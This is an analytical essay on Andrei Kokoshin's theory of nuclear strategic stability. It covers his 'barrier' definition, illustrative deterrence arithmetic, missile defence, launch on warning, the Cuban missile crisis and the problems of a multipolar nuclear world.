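# Andrei Kokoshin's theory of strategic stability in a multipolar world

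## Kokoshin's writings and definition of strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear powers have no good reason to strike first and shocks do not push them into nuclear war. The idea grew out of the Soviet-American confrontation, and since the 1980s diplomats, officers and scholars have used it to argue about which weapons and treaties make such a war less likely. Andrei Kokoshin, a Russian scholar who also held high office in his country's defence establishment, has worked on one version of it for about four decades. His version is a theory in a fairly loose sense, closer to a way of judging a nuclear relationship than to a set of equations. It began with two superpowers and now has to be applied to a multipolar world, in which several independent nuclear powers face one another.

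Kokoshin trained as an engineer at Bauman Moscow State Technical University and then became deputy director of the Institute of USA and Canadian Studies, part of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to Moscow State University's *Andrei A. Kokoshin*, a short official biography, he later became first deputy defence minister of Russia, secretary of the Defence Council and secretary of the Security Council, then sat for three successive terms in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, and served as dean of the university's Faculty of World Politics. His government work is relevant to his theory because he had a hand in shaping one of the arsenals he analyses. Kokoshin (2024), in *Вопросы стратегического ядерного и неядерного сдерживания в политике национальной безопасности России* (roughly, "Strategic nuclear and non-nuclear deterrence in Russia's national security policy"), recalls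 helping to prepare the Security Council's decisions of July 1998, which kept Russia's three-part force of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

### Deterrence and the 1990 definition

Deterring an adversary means threatening a response whose harm to the adversary would outweigh its gains from attacking. Nuclear deterrence is vulnerable because an attacker may try to destroy the means of response. A first strike opens a nuclear war, and in its most dangerous form it targets the other side's nuclear weapons and the command posts and communications that control them. A retaliatory strike is the attack the victim can still deliver with its surviving forces. Unacceptable damage is the level of expected damage that would deter an attacker.

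Kokoshin set out this logic in 1987 in "Nuclear Weapons and Strategic Stability", a two-part article written with Alexei Arbatov and A.A. Vasilyev for a Moscow journal. A translation appeared in 1988 in JPRS's *USA*, a US government series. In earlier wars an army stood between the enemy and the population, but nuclear missiles pass over armies, so a country can devastate its attacker without first defeating the attacker's troops. They concluded that an attack can succeed only if the aggressor prevents retaliation or reduces it to a bearable level. A missile that survives a surprise attack in a hardened silo, or a submarine that the enemy cannot find, therefore does more to defend the country than a shield over its cities would. A state can also plan to launch on warning (*otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*), firing after it detects an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive.

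In June 1990 the two superpowers adopted this reasoning as a shared aim in the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms*. They undertook to seek agreements that would make their forces more survivable, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike and set an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. In *Stability by Any Other Name*, a study of how Russian and American official documents use the term "strategic stability", McDowell identifies the statement as the first use on which both governments agreed. When later writers refer to the classical definition, most mean the short version, that neither side has an incentive to strike first.

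Zolotarev (2017) argues in *Strategic Stability Revisited* that neither side has an incentive to strike first because each government understands that retaliation is inevitable and that the damage would be unacceptable. The definition assumes this reasoning, which makes it useful to negotiators, who can ask whether a missile or treaty clause helps weapons survive. But Zolotarev also notes that the definition fits the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 badly. The American nuclear arsenal was then about ten times the size of the Soviet one, so mutual retaliation was far from assured, yet deterrence still worked. Zolotarev credits politics, and above all Khrushchev and Kennedy, because the two militaries would have clashed if the decision had been theirs. If that is right, comparing forces explains only part of what restrains nuclear powers.

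### The barrier

Kokoshin's own definition is wider. It appears in Kokoshin (2013), *Политико-военные и военно-стратегические проблемы национальной безопасности России и международной безопасности* ("Political-military and military-strategic problems of Russia's national security and international security"), and three retired generals, Yuri Baluyevsky, V.P. Volodin and V.Ya. Potapov, single it out and quote it in their preface to the book. In this definition, the main aspect of stability is a "potential barrier". Outside disturbances may push the whole military-strategic "supersystem" over that barrier into a different state, in which states stop dealing with one another as they do in peacetime and follow a military logic that leads to nuclear war.

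Physicists use this phrase. A ball resting in a hollow rolls back after a small push, but if a push carries it over the rim, it keeps rolling downhill on its own. The height of the rim is the barrier. On this reading, stability is the size of the shock that the relationship can absorb, so a tense relationship with a high barrier is more stable than a calm one with a low barrier.

The 1987 article describes a "dynamic macrosystem" that closely resembles the "supersystem". Its main element is strategic offensive weapons, but it also includes conventional forces and the resources and institutions on each side that could help start or avert a nuclear conflict. Arbatov, Vasilyev and Kokoshin write that stability depends on a material parameter (the balance of nuclear power and the ability to retaliate) and a political one (the international situation and the level of tension). They expect the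 political parameter to matter more as arsenals shrink.

The difference from the 1990 definition is easiest to see in a crisis. "No incentive to strike first" describes a government's decision that it would not gain from attacking, but a barrier can also fail when nobody has decided to attack. Kokoshin's treatment of the Cuban crisis, as Baluyevsky, Volodin and Potapov report it, centres on this possibility. Both sides raised the readiness of their forces, which made military sense and put political pressure on the opponent, but also made accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons more likely. Kokoshin adds that the safeguards against such use generally work more reliably when tension is low. The alerts meant to deter the other side therefore lowered the barrier for both sides when they most needed it. An account of incentives alone can miss this danger, because it can arise even if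 neither government wants war.

The wider definition is harder to apply. Negotiators can at least count survivable missiles, but nobody can measure the height of the barrier or know for certain where it stood until someone has crossed it. A broad definition is also easier to abuse. Russia's 2010 military doctrine lists attempts to destabilise individual states and regions in the same item as attempts to undermine strategic stability. McDowell thinks this probably refers to the "colour revolutions" in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, and reads later documents as also bringing in the control of information across borders. Arbatov, Kokoshin's co-author of 1987, has remarked that few concepts are "more commonly used–and abused". However, the barrier definition does not oblige anyone to accept these official positions. It counts a disturbance only if there is some path by which it could move nuclear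 powers from peacetime dealings to the logic of nuclear war, so a change of government in a neighbouring country would not count merely because Moscow dislikes it.

### Equilibrium and stability

Kokoshin distinguishes stability from equilibrium, the numerical balance of forces. According to the passages quoted in the preface to the 2013 book, the two words once meant much the same thing, but equilibrium now refers to the quantities in the nuclear system and stability to its quality. Kokoshin's reason, which echoes mechanics, is that an equilibrium may be stable or unstable. For example, a pencil balanced on its point is in equilibrium but unstable.

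Some invented numbers show how equal forces can be dangerous. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in fixed silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. By firing 20 missiles, either country can destroy all 100 of the other's and still have 80 left. The forces match exactly, yet each government knows that whoever waits may lose everything. Now give every missile a single warhead. An attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and is left with nothing, facing an enemy with 50 missiles. The numbers are as equal as before and the reason to strike first has gone. (Real arsenals also include submarines and bombers, which make a clean sweep far harder.)

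The 1987 article uses as an example the American deployment of Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in Western Europe, which began in December 1983. The Soviet Union responded by placing new missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia and weapons in waters near the American coast. Arbatov, Vasilyev and Kokoshin argued that this restored parity, but at a higher level and with less stability, because missiles close to their targets left each leadership very little time to check a warning before deciding how to respond. The article's second part gives the flight time of the Pershing II as 8 to 12 minutes, compared with 25 to 30 for a land-based intercontinental missile.

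The example illustrates the distinction well, but it is poor history. The three authors begin with the American deployment and blame the arms race on "militarist groups in the West". Zolotarev, who was deputy director of Kokoshin's old institute, starts earlier, with the Soviet deployment of the mobile Pioneer missile, which led the United States to send the Pershings. The point about warning time still holds after this correction, and it applies to both sides' missiles.

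The distinction between equilibrium and stability has two practical implications. First, a country can restore equilibrium alone by building more weapons, but it can seldom restore stability alone, because stability also depends on what the other side fears. Arbatov, Vasilyev and Kokoshin call this the requirement of mutuality and use it to argue for negotiated limits. Second, arms cuts can reduce stability if they leave a growing share of the remaining weapons, or the systems that command them, open to attack. The two countries would then have fewer weapons but a stronger temptation to use them early.

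Equilibrium still has a place in Kokoshin's theory. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that, within limits, differences in the size of arsenals stop mattering, so he rejects the idea that Russia must match its rival in launchers, warheads or the weight its missiles can lift. He therefore prefers an asymmetric response, which counters a rival's weapon or defence by cheaper, different means instead of copying it. But the 1987 paper concedes that a large numerical lead would reduce stability even if it gave no ability to disarm the opponent, because the weaker side would start building more weapons and agreements would become harder to reach.

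### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Western writers usually divide the subject differently, into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability means there is no pressure to strike first when war seems near, and arms-race stability means there is no pressure to build more weapons in response to the other side's weapons or defences. McDowell follows a formula credited to Edward Warner in combining the two into a baseline definition of strategic stability, and treats this definition as one of the narrowest available.

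Kokoshin does not use the Western terms "crisis stability" and "arms-race stability" in the 1987 article or the 2024 one, although much of their content is there. In 1987, Arbatov, Vasilyev and Kokoshin wrote that stability means primarily the probability of nuclear war under a given balance of power, which includes crisis stability but is broader. They then asked how easily one side could tip the balance and how hard it would be for the other to restore it, which is close to arms-race stability. They also asked how well the balance lends itself to negotiated and verifiable reductions, which neither Western term covers separately. In 2024, Kokoshin distinguished general stability across the whole system from regional stability within a part of it. He wants planners to assess how each military demonstration, such as a missile test or a bomber flight, affects both.

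The Western terms are still useful because a measure can improve one kind of stability and weaken the other. Arbatov, Vasilyev and Kokoshin give the example of better early-warning and command systems, which improve crisis stability by reducing the danger of accidental or unauthorised launch. But a rival may mistake these systems for preparations to fight and win a nuclear war, and may arm in response. The three writers recommended that the two sides study such systems jointly.

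### The texts from the 1980s to 2024

Baluyevsky, Volodin and Potapov date Kokoshin's first important works on stability to the 1980s and note that some were secret. The open ones include a 1985 article with the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov on nuclear weapons and international security, the two-part article of 1987 and a 1989 book, *В поисках выхода* ("In search of a way out"). In 1987 the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat also issued a report on strategic stability under radical nuclear reductions. The 1987 article relies on this report for the claim that the balance can hold despite considerable differences in numbers and for the warning that reductions need careful design.

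Kokoshin's 2003 book on nuclear conflicts in the twenty-first century introduced pre-nuclear deterrence, the threat of long-range conventional precision strikes before any use of nuclear weapons. In 2011 he devoted a book to strategic stability, *Проблемы обеспечения стратегической стабильности* ("Problems of ensuring strategic stability"). That June, Harvard's Belfer Center published his English paper *Ensuring Strategic Stability in the Past and Present*. In the foreword, Graham Allison, the centre's director, recommends the paper partly as a guide to how Moscow thinks about missile defence. Allison writes that Russian policymakers regard the link between offence and defence as being as certain as the law of gravity, while many in Washington treat the two separately. He presents Kokoshin as a comprehensive exponent of "the Russian argument", which is a fair description because the paper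 is both analysis and advocacy. The Belfer Center published a second Kokoshin paper, *Reflections on the Cuban Missile Crisis in the Context of Strategic Stability*, in 2012.

According to its preface, the 2013 book contains a new version of the theory. The preface praises the book warmly, but its three writers were not very independent. All three sat on the book's editorial council, Potapov had written with Kokoshin on military doctrine in 2009, and Baluyevsky would co-author a 2021 book on escalation. "New version" seems generous for the core ideas. The 2013 book's sentence about the destructive force of nuclear weapons levelling out differences between arsenals matches one in the 1987 article almost word for word. Kokoshin had kept that part of the theory unchanged through the end of the Soviet Union and a decade in and around government.

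The policy that Kokoshin attaches to this definition has changed. In 1987 he and his co-authors held that the main way to strengthen stability was to reduce nuclear weapons, eventually to zero, and that no country could secure it alone. In 2024 he saw no alternative to nuclear deterrence for Russia in the foreseeable future and counted reliable Russian deterrence among the most important conditions of strategic stability in the world. He cited Vladimir Putin at length, including Putin's dismissal of American interest in stability talks as demagogy, and described the war in Ukraine as a Western proxy war against Russia. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since forces that can survive and retaliate were always part of the definition. But the requirement of mutuality, which was central in 1987, has almost disappeared from the later article, and the definition of stability does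 not explain why.

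## How to judge whether two nuclear powers are stable

To apply Kokoshin's definition to two countries, an analyst has to work out what would happen if either attacked the other. For this, Kokoshin borrows from Yuri Trutnev, a Soviet and Russian nuclear weapons scientist who calculated the necessary size of a deterrent force from three quantities: the total explosive power of the warheads, the share of the force that would survive an enemy's first strike, and the share of the survivors that would get through every layer of the enemy's missile, space and air defences.

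A simple formula shows how the quantities work together:

delivered warheads = N × s × p

N is the number of warheads before the attack, s is the share that survives, and p is the share of those that gets through. The formula and the numbers that follow are only an illustration. Trutnev starts from explosive power, so counting warheads instead is fair only if they are all about equally powerful.

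Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, of which 30 per cent would survive a surprise attack, and 80 per cent of those would get through. Then 240 warheads (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.8) would reach the attacker. If the prospect of 200 is enough to deter the attacker, it has no incentive to strike first. The analyst then repeats the calculation with the roles swapped.

Ivan Kalugin and Dmitry Stefanovich, writing for the Russian International Affairs Council, ran a more detailed calculation of this kind using published estimates of real arsenals. They converted every warhead into 100-kiloton equivalents. The area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its yield, so an 800-kiloton warhead counts as four, not eight. In their model, a surprise American attack leaves Russia with about 14 per cent of its delivery systems, while a surprise Russian attack leaves the United States with 30 per cent, mostly on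 submarines. Even so, they conclude that the remaining Russian forces could hit every major American city.

### Missile defence and the asymmetric response

If the rival builds defences that halve p, only 120 warheads arrive, fewer than the 200 needed to deter. The threatened country can get back to 200 in several ways.

| Situation | N | s | p | Warheads delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 240 |
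| Rival's defences halve p | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 120 |
| Response: more warheads | about 1,667 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 200 |
| Response: better protection | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 200 |
| Response: better penetration | 1,000 | 0.3 | about 0.67 | 200 |

Adding 667 warheads solves the problem but creates another, because the rival has to assume that they could also be used in a first strike. Hardening silos or moving missiles around on trucks threatens the rival much less. Kokoshin prefers this asymmetric response, with which a country that has fewer warheads than its rival can still pass the test if it protects them well.

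A weak missile defence can still matter, because after a first strike it faces only the warheads that survived. If 60 interceptors each stop one warhead, 94 per cent of a 1,000-warhead attack gets through, but only 80 per cent of a retaliation with 300 surviving warheads. A 1983 American intelligence estimate, quoted by Podvig (2013), judged that Soviet leaders would put little trust in their defences against a full-scale attack but would value them against a weakened retaliation. Soviet leaders drew the same conclusion about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American programme for ground- and space-based missile defences that Ronald Reagan proposed that year.

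The effect of a missile defence on stability also depends on what it protects. Interceptors around cities lower the other side's p, while interceptors around missile silos raise their owner's s. Kalugin and Stefanovich estimate that destroying a silo protected this way would take around ten warheads instead of two, and they consider this stabilising. Moscow's own missile defence is harder to classify. Kokoshin credits it with preserving the national command under a limited strike and giving leaders more time to decide on a response, both of which are stabilising. But it also covers a capital city, so an American planner could object to it on the same grounds as Russians object to American interceptors.

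The Soviet Union responded to SDI first symmetrically and then asymmetrically, according to Podvig, who reconstructed the episode from Soviet documents. The symmetric response came in July 1985, when the leadership approved two large research programmes, one for ground-based missile defences and one for weapons in space. The defence industry had pushed for them, and worries about stability had almost no influence on its proposals. The asymmetric response took shape after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. It included missiles with a shorter boost phase (the minutes when their engines burn and they are easiest to spot), decoys, manoeuvring warheads and harder silos. These measures relied mostly on proven technology and cost relatively little.

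The Soviet Union never deployed these countermeasures, which were contingency plans in case arms control failed. But Podvig finds that having the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms cuts while SDI continued. The episode is good evidence for Kokoshin's preference for asymmetric responses. It also shows that a government does not automatically choose one, even when its scientists have explained the case for it.

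### Launch on warning

The share s matters only if a country waits for the attack to arrive. If the country in the example launched all its missiles on warning, up to 800 warheads would get through the original defences instead of 240. Kokoshin endorses a Russian measure that defines the contribution of early warning as this difference, here 560 warheads. He regards the threat of launch on warning as an important extra deterrent to anyone who hopes to disarm Russia or kill its leadership in a first strike. Zolotarev goes further and dates strategic stability in its present sense to when warning systems and constantly ready missiles made such a launch possible.

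Bogdanov (2022), in *Стратегическая стабильность* ("Strategic stability"), reports that Russian military specialists judge stability by whether the two sides are roughly equal in a first strike, a launch on warning and a retaliatory strike. Bogdanov finds this standard convenient but incomplete, partly because nobody can be sure how much of a retaliatory force would survive.

Launching under attack risks starting a war over a false alarm, because leaders would have only minutes to decide from sensor data and cannot call a ballistic missile back. Kokoshin therefore wants early warning to be exceptionally reliable, and his 2013 book lists errors in warning systems among the causes of accidental war. Kalugin and Stefanovich find that launching under attack satisfies any reasonable standard of deterrence, and infer that lowering the readiness of missiles would harm stability. But their model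 contains no false alarms, so it can show only the benefits of high readiness.

The fewer warheads a country expects to be able to deliver after an attack, the stronger the temptation to launch on warning. A government that expects to deliver 240 can wait to see whether the alarm is real, but one that expects to deliver 120 may feel it has to launch before it knows. Medium-sized missile defences could therefore make an accidental war more likely even if they never made a deliberate first strike attractive, and this may be the most serious objection to them.

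### How much damage deters

The figure of 200 in the example is arbitrary, as any other figure would be. Kokoshin agrees with specialists who say that unacceptable damage has no scientific measure. He thinks researchers from several disciplines could at least establish a range, and he wants them to include the medical and climatic effects of nuclear explosions. He also accepts that what counts as unacceptable depends on how the adversary's leaders perceive the damage, and therefore on the psychology of particular people and groups.

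Podvig (2012) concludes in *The Myth of Strategic Stability* that governments decide how many weapons they need for deterrence by looking at how many they have. He compares two estimates from the 1980s. American intelligence agencies calculated that after a surprise Soviet attack, the surviving bombers, submarines or land-based missiles could each destroy about 70 per cent of the Soviet economy on their own, yet the United States still worried that this might not deter. A Soviet document from the end of the decade estimated that Soviet retaliation would hit about 80 targets on American territory. Its writers seemed satisfied with this, although the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 strategic warheads at the time.

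This uncertainty can change the conclusion. If 100 warheads were enough to deter, the 120 in the table would still be enough, and the rival's defences would not have made the relationship unstable. If deterrence took 300, the country would have had too few from the start. The calculation alone therefore cannot establish that two countries are stable. It is more useful for comparing measures, since hardening a silo raises the number of delivered warheads whatever the threshold is.

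### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a hard case for any test based on forces. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told Kokoshin in the 1980s that the United States had then led by 17 to 1 in warheads that could reach the other side's territory in a single launch. (Zolotarev's tenfold lead refers to whole arsenals.) The Soviet Union would almost certainly have failed a test with a threshold of 200. But McNamara's analysts had calculated that even with this lead, the United States could not be sure of destroying every Soviet weapon able to reach it. Kokoshin adds that the Soviet Union could also have struck American allies and American troops abroad.

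Counting missiles is also misleading in the case of Cuba. Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who helped plan the deployment, argued that 40 missiles did not radically change the strategic balance. Kokoshin disagrees because their short flight time might have allowed them to destroy the American government and disrupt military command before the United States could respond, which could have left nobody to order the surviving forces into action.

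The more immediate danger came from weapons that the two governments did not fully control. Neither the Soviet missiles in Cuba nor the nuclear torpedoes on four Soviet submarines had electronic locks to prevent a launch without Moscow's order. The submarine crews were working in compartments as hot as 50°C. Kokoshin also cites Graham Allison's account that Turkish pilots of NATO aircraft, on alert with live nuclear bombs, could have decided on their own to take off and bomb Moscow. The Soviet commander in Cuba at first had permission to use short-range nuclear missiles against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow, although a later order may have withdrawn that permission.

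All of this lowered the barrier in Kokoshin's definition, though N × s × p does not include it. A submarine captain who believes that war has started could decide to fire without knowing what share of the American arsenal would survive. McDowell also looks beyond retaliatory forces, because limited nuclear use now seems more likely than an attempt to destroy an opponent's whole arsenal.

Political control and communication did much to end the crisis. McNamara proposed a naval blockade, which postponed a decision on air strikes, and then supervised the movements of individual ships. Kokoshin considers the talks between Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin and the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, decisive. The two governments also used unofficial channels, including Georgii Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who met or telephoned Robert Kennedy 31 times between May 1961 and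 December 1962. Kokoshin argues that such channels must deliver messages quickly and completely, without the intermediary's own speculation, and he judges that these mostly did.

In the public settlement, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. He also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Afterwards the two governments set up a hotline between their leaders, which made the next crisis easier to manage, but the arms race accelerated. The 17-to-1 American lead had not made a first strike safe, and it gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build up its forces. Soviet officers had also found the American inspections of their departing ships humiliating, and Kokoshin recalls senior officers speaking of a promise never to let it happen again. He attributes the rapid growth of Soviet intercontinental forces to this "syndrome" and believes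 the American advantage was gone by 1972.

### Savelyev's and Podvig's objections

Alexander Savelyev, who wrote proposals for Russian military doctrine with Kokoshin in 2009, now rejects the test's premise of a massive surprise attack between equals. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Strategic Stability, Missile Defense* (2023), he calls such an attack completely improbable. The victim would notice the preparations, disperse its bombers and send more submarines to sea, so far more of its forces would survive than the model assumes.

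Savelyev argues that missile defence does not deserve its reputation as destabilising, because no system is certain to stop every warhead, and a single one that got through could devastate the attacker's capital. He also thinks that attackers deter themselves, because even a government certain of military success would have to consider the political, legal and other consequences of using nuclear weapons first. He suggests that this may have restrained the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, though he admits he has no direct evidence.

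Kokoshin's reasoning provides a good answer to the point about surprise. The dispersal that Savelyev relies on raises s, but it also means putting forces on alert, and in 1962 the alerts helped to create the danger. The four submarines in the Caribbean were hard to destroy in a first strike, but they were also among the most likely places for a nuclear war to begin. The Cuban crisis is weak evidence about self-deterrence. Kennedy did not use his enormous advantage, but his government also expected some Soviet weapons to survive, so it is impossible to tell whether self-deterrence or the prospect of retaliation held him back.

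Savelyev has a stronger case on current missile defence. Kalugin and Stefanovich compare about 250 surviving Russian warheads with 40 to 60 American interceptors, so at least 190 would get through even if every interceptor hit. Kokoshin himself writes that Russian missiles can overcome any existing or prospective American defence, even in the worst conditions. If that is true, American defences do not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, and the argument of the 2011 paper, which Allison summarises as a fear that they eventually will, is much weaker. The narrower concerns that remain are the cost of keeping up with American defences and the effect of deep arms cuts, since 60 interceptors matter more when fewer warheads survive.

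Podvig doubts the concept of strategic stability itself. He argues that its assumptions are arbitrary, so governments can call almost any balance stable or dangerous to suit their politics. His main example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited Soviet and American missile defences. He points out that the two governments agreed to these limits only after concluding that the defences would not work, whereas supporters of the concept see the treaty as the theory put into practice. He also notes that Russia overlooked the dangers of missile defence whenever it wanted an agreement, as in 1991 and 2010. He considers the pursuit of stability the most serious obstacle to nuclear disarmament, because there is always another threat that countries must resolve before they can cut their arsenals.

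Kokoshin's historical account partly supports this. When McNamara proposed limits on missile defence in 1967, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, indignantly refused to restrict defensive weapons. Kokoshin also says that both sides lost faith in missile shields in the late 1960s, as missiles began to carry several warheads and better means of penetrating defences. He still treats the ABM Treaty as a cornerstone of stability and the American withdrawal in 2002 as a source of lasting harm. These views are compatible, because a treaty can be valuable even if its signatories gave up little to get it. This one spared each side from planning for defences the other might build.

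Podvig's alternative is for countries to build relationships in which they consciously leave such threats out of their security calculations. His own research on SDI suggests that this is hard to do without making those calculations. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig 2017) concludes that SDI was not a decisive factor in advancing arms control, and his earlier paper describes Soviet leaders who were eager for reductions and saw the programme as an obstacle. They stopped treating it as one in 1987, once their engineers had shown them affordable ways to get missiles through the defence. The Soviet leaders already wanted reductions, but they needed a technical answer about p before they could agree to a treaty.

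## How the judgement changes with more than two nuclear powers

With two nuclear powers, an analyst has one pair to study. Three powers form three pairs, and the nine states that have nuclear weapons today (Russia, the United States, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) form 36. Each pair needs two calculations, one for an attack in each direction. Many of the 36 pairs hardly matter; nobody expects Britain to attack France, for example. Trenin (2019), in *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*, argues that nuclear multipolarity was mostly imaginary until India and Pakistan built their arsenals. Before then, Britain and France coordinated their defence policies closely with Washington, and China kept a low profile.

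The pairs also affect one another, which is the harder problem. The country in the earlier invented example could deliver 240 warheads and needed 200 to deter its rival. If that country, A, has two rivals, B and C, it passes the test against each of them separately. But if B and C act together, A can send 120 warheads to each, which deters neither, or all 240 to one, which leaves the other unpunished. Even if B attacks alone, A has only 40 warheads left after hitting B with 200, and C can then dictate terms to A.

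The figure of 240 is also too high for a joint attack, because two attackers destroy more warheads than one does. If a strike by either rival leaves 30 per cent of A's warheads, and the second strike leaves 30 per cent of those, only 9 per cent survive both. (Submarines at sea might escape both attackers, so a real country would probably keep more.) As before, 80 per cent of the surviving warheads get through the enemy's defences.

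| Situation | Warheads before the attack | Share surviving | Warheads delivered | Needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks A | 1,000 | 0.3 | 240 | 200 |
| B and C attack A together | 1,000 | 0.09 | 72 | 400 |
| The same, after A adds 667 warheads | 1,667 | 0.09 | 120 | 400 |
| The same, after A protects its forces instead | 1,000 | 0.5 | 400 | 400 |
| A attacks B after adding 667 warheads | 1,000 | 0.2 | 160 | 200 |

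Adding warheads leaves A well short of 400 and makes B fail a test it had passed, because fewer of B's forces would survive. If B builds more warheads in reply, C has to redo its own calculation, even if it has no quarrel with B. Better protection solves A's problem without weakening B or C. Kokoshin's preference for an asymmetric response is therefore more persuasive with three powers than with two, because a numerical build-up alarms two rivals at once.

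A lower threshold would change this result. Trenin writes that in the twenty-first century any nuclear attack on a large city counts as unacceptable. If so, even the 72 warheads in the worst case, 36 for each attacker, would be more than enough, and adding powers would hardly worsen the arithmetic. The danger would come mainly from the accidents and misjudgements in Kokoshin's barrier definition, which multiply with the number of powers. For example, a radar may detect missiles rising from the sea without showing whose submarine fired them.

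### New nuclear states and non-state groups

Kokoshin's 2007 Belfer Center paper, *Nuclear Conflict in the Twenty-first Century*, sorts possible nuclear conflicts by participant. He considers the "old" nuclear powers (the United States, Russia and China), India and Pakistan, a possible "multipolar" configuration that could emerge if more countries built nuclear weapons, and states and radical organisations that use terrorist methods. He argues that the probability of nuclear conflict had been rising since the end of the 1990s and that governments had no adequate response.

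Kokoshin feared that new nuclear states would make nuclear relations unstable and uncontrollable. He wanted Russia and the United States to work together to prevent this, above all in Iran and North Korea, and to involve China, India and the European Union. He thought Russia should use its then friendly relations with Washington to talk the Americans out of harmful actions, rather than follow them as a "junior partner". In the foreword to Kokoshin's 2011 paper, Graham Allison added Pakistan's growing instability and doubts about the non-proliferation regime to these dangers.

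The two-power test would not apply to a terrorist group with a nuclear weapon. Such a group may have no cities or territory to retaliate against, so no number of surviving warheads would be sure to deter it. Kokoshin therefore turns to preventing such groups from getting fissile material or the services and information needed to make a weapon. This policy is sensible, but his theory of stability adds little to it.

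For states, the decisive step towards nuclear weapons is political. Trenin argues from North Korea's success that any modern state can build a nuclear deterrent if it is willing to make great sacrifices. He thinks the 2003 American-led invasion of Iraq and NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya led some governments to want one. If Trenin is right, export controls can only delay a determined government, and Kokoshin is right to emphasise joint diplomacy.

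Karaganov and Suslov (2019), two Russian foreign-policy scholars, do not share Kokoshin's alarm. They wrote *Новое понимание и пути укрепления многосторонней стратегической стабильности* ("A new understanding of multilateral strategic stability and ways to strengthen it") after a discussion among specialists at the Russian Foreign Ministry, and they see benefits in the proliferation that has already happened. In their account, the mere suspicion that North Korea could land one warhead on the American mainland made Washington drop its threats and negotiate, and India and Pakistan stopped fighting major wars once Pakistan had nuclear weapons. The specialists disagreed about further proliferation. Some thought it almost inevitable, with Iran first and then perhaps Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Japan and South Korea. Others expected these governments to conclude that the risks outweighed the gains.

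The two views can be reconciled, because a new arsenal may deter one enemy and still make the world more dangerous overall. A tenth nuclear state would add nine pairs of nuclear states to the existing 36, and another set of warning systems, commanders and safeguards that could fail. Karaganov and Suslov accept part of this argument. They warn that nuclear use between India and Pakistan would break the taboo on nuclear weapons, and that if the state collapsed in Pakistan or North Korea, non-state groups could obtain warheads.

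### System-wide and regional stability

Kokoshin's 2024 distinction between system-wide and regional stability is his most useful tool for this problem, because it lets an analyst say that a deployment stabilises one region and destabilises the rest, or the reverse. He applies the distinction only to military demonstrations, but it works at least as well for treaties and deployments.

The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a good example. The treaty, signed in 1987, banned Soviet and American land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China never joined and built many such missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, but Luchina (2025), in *Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle*, thinks the need to counterbalance China's missiles probably drove the decision. In 2024 the United States placed launchers for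 Tomahawk missiles, with a range of up to 1,800 kilometres, on the Philippine island of Luzon. It also announced plans to deploy missiles in Germany from 2026, and in August 2025 Russia ended its own moratorium on deploying missiles of this class. If Luchina is right about the motive, a military problem in East Asia helped end a treaty that had protected Europe.

Help from one nuclear power to another can also affect a third. Russia has helped China build an early-warning system, which Luchina says may allow China to adopt launch on warning. This makes a surprise attack on China less attractive, but it also means the United States has to worry about false alarms in another country.

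Kokoshin's article gives no method for weighing a regional gain against a system-wide loss, or for combining judgements about several pairs of nuclear powers into one about the whole system. In the INF case, an American planner might have accepted more risk in Europe for a better position in Asia, and a Russian planner would have wanted the opposite. Distinguishing regional from system-wide effects helps the planners see what they disagree about, but it isn't enough to determine who is right.

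### China's build-up

Kokoshin and Zlata Kokoshina (2024), in *Современные геополитические трансформации* ("Modern geopolitical transformations"), write that a multipolar system has been forming over the past ten to fifteen years. They name Russia, the United States and China as its most important centres of power and India as a potential one. They doubt that the European Union or Japan will become an independent centre in the foreseeable future, in Japan's case because of its close ties to the United States. They therefore do not see a new world order dominated by Washington and Beijing, although they describe a major shift in the balance between the two. Trenin also thinks that a new bipolar age has not arrived and probably never will.

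Russia's place among the three leading powers depends heavily on its nuclear weapons. Kokoshin and Kokoshina put China's share of world industrial output at 29 per cent and the United States' share of the world economy at about a quarter, while Trenin calls Russia's economic weight relatively minor. Kokoshin and Kokoshina's article is also partly advocacy, since it blames the United States and its allies for resisting multipolarity and for provoking many of the conflicts that accompany it. But their picture of three leading powers is becoming more accurate in the nuclear field as China's arsenal grows.

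In his article on deterrence, Kokoshin reports estimates that China's strategic forces could reach current American and Russian levels within this decade. China has added missile submarines to its land-based missiles and is close to completing its nuclear triad with a modern intercontinental bomber. He expects parity to create a "radically different" situation, with many consequences for strategic stability that are still hard to predict and that he does not try to forecast.

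The date looks too early. Luchina cites a Pentagon estimate of 600 Chinese warheads in 2024 and forecasts of about 1,000 by 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. Russia's last published count was 1,549 deployed warheads in September 2022, and the United States' was 1,419 in March 2023. On these figures, China would approach the Russian and American levels in the mid-2030s. Even this comparison overstates China's relative strength, because the Chinese estimates cover all its warheads, while the Russian and American counts leave out those in storage.

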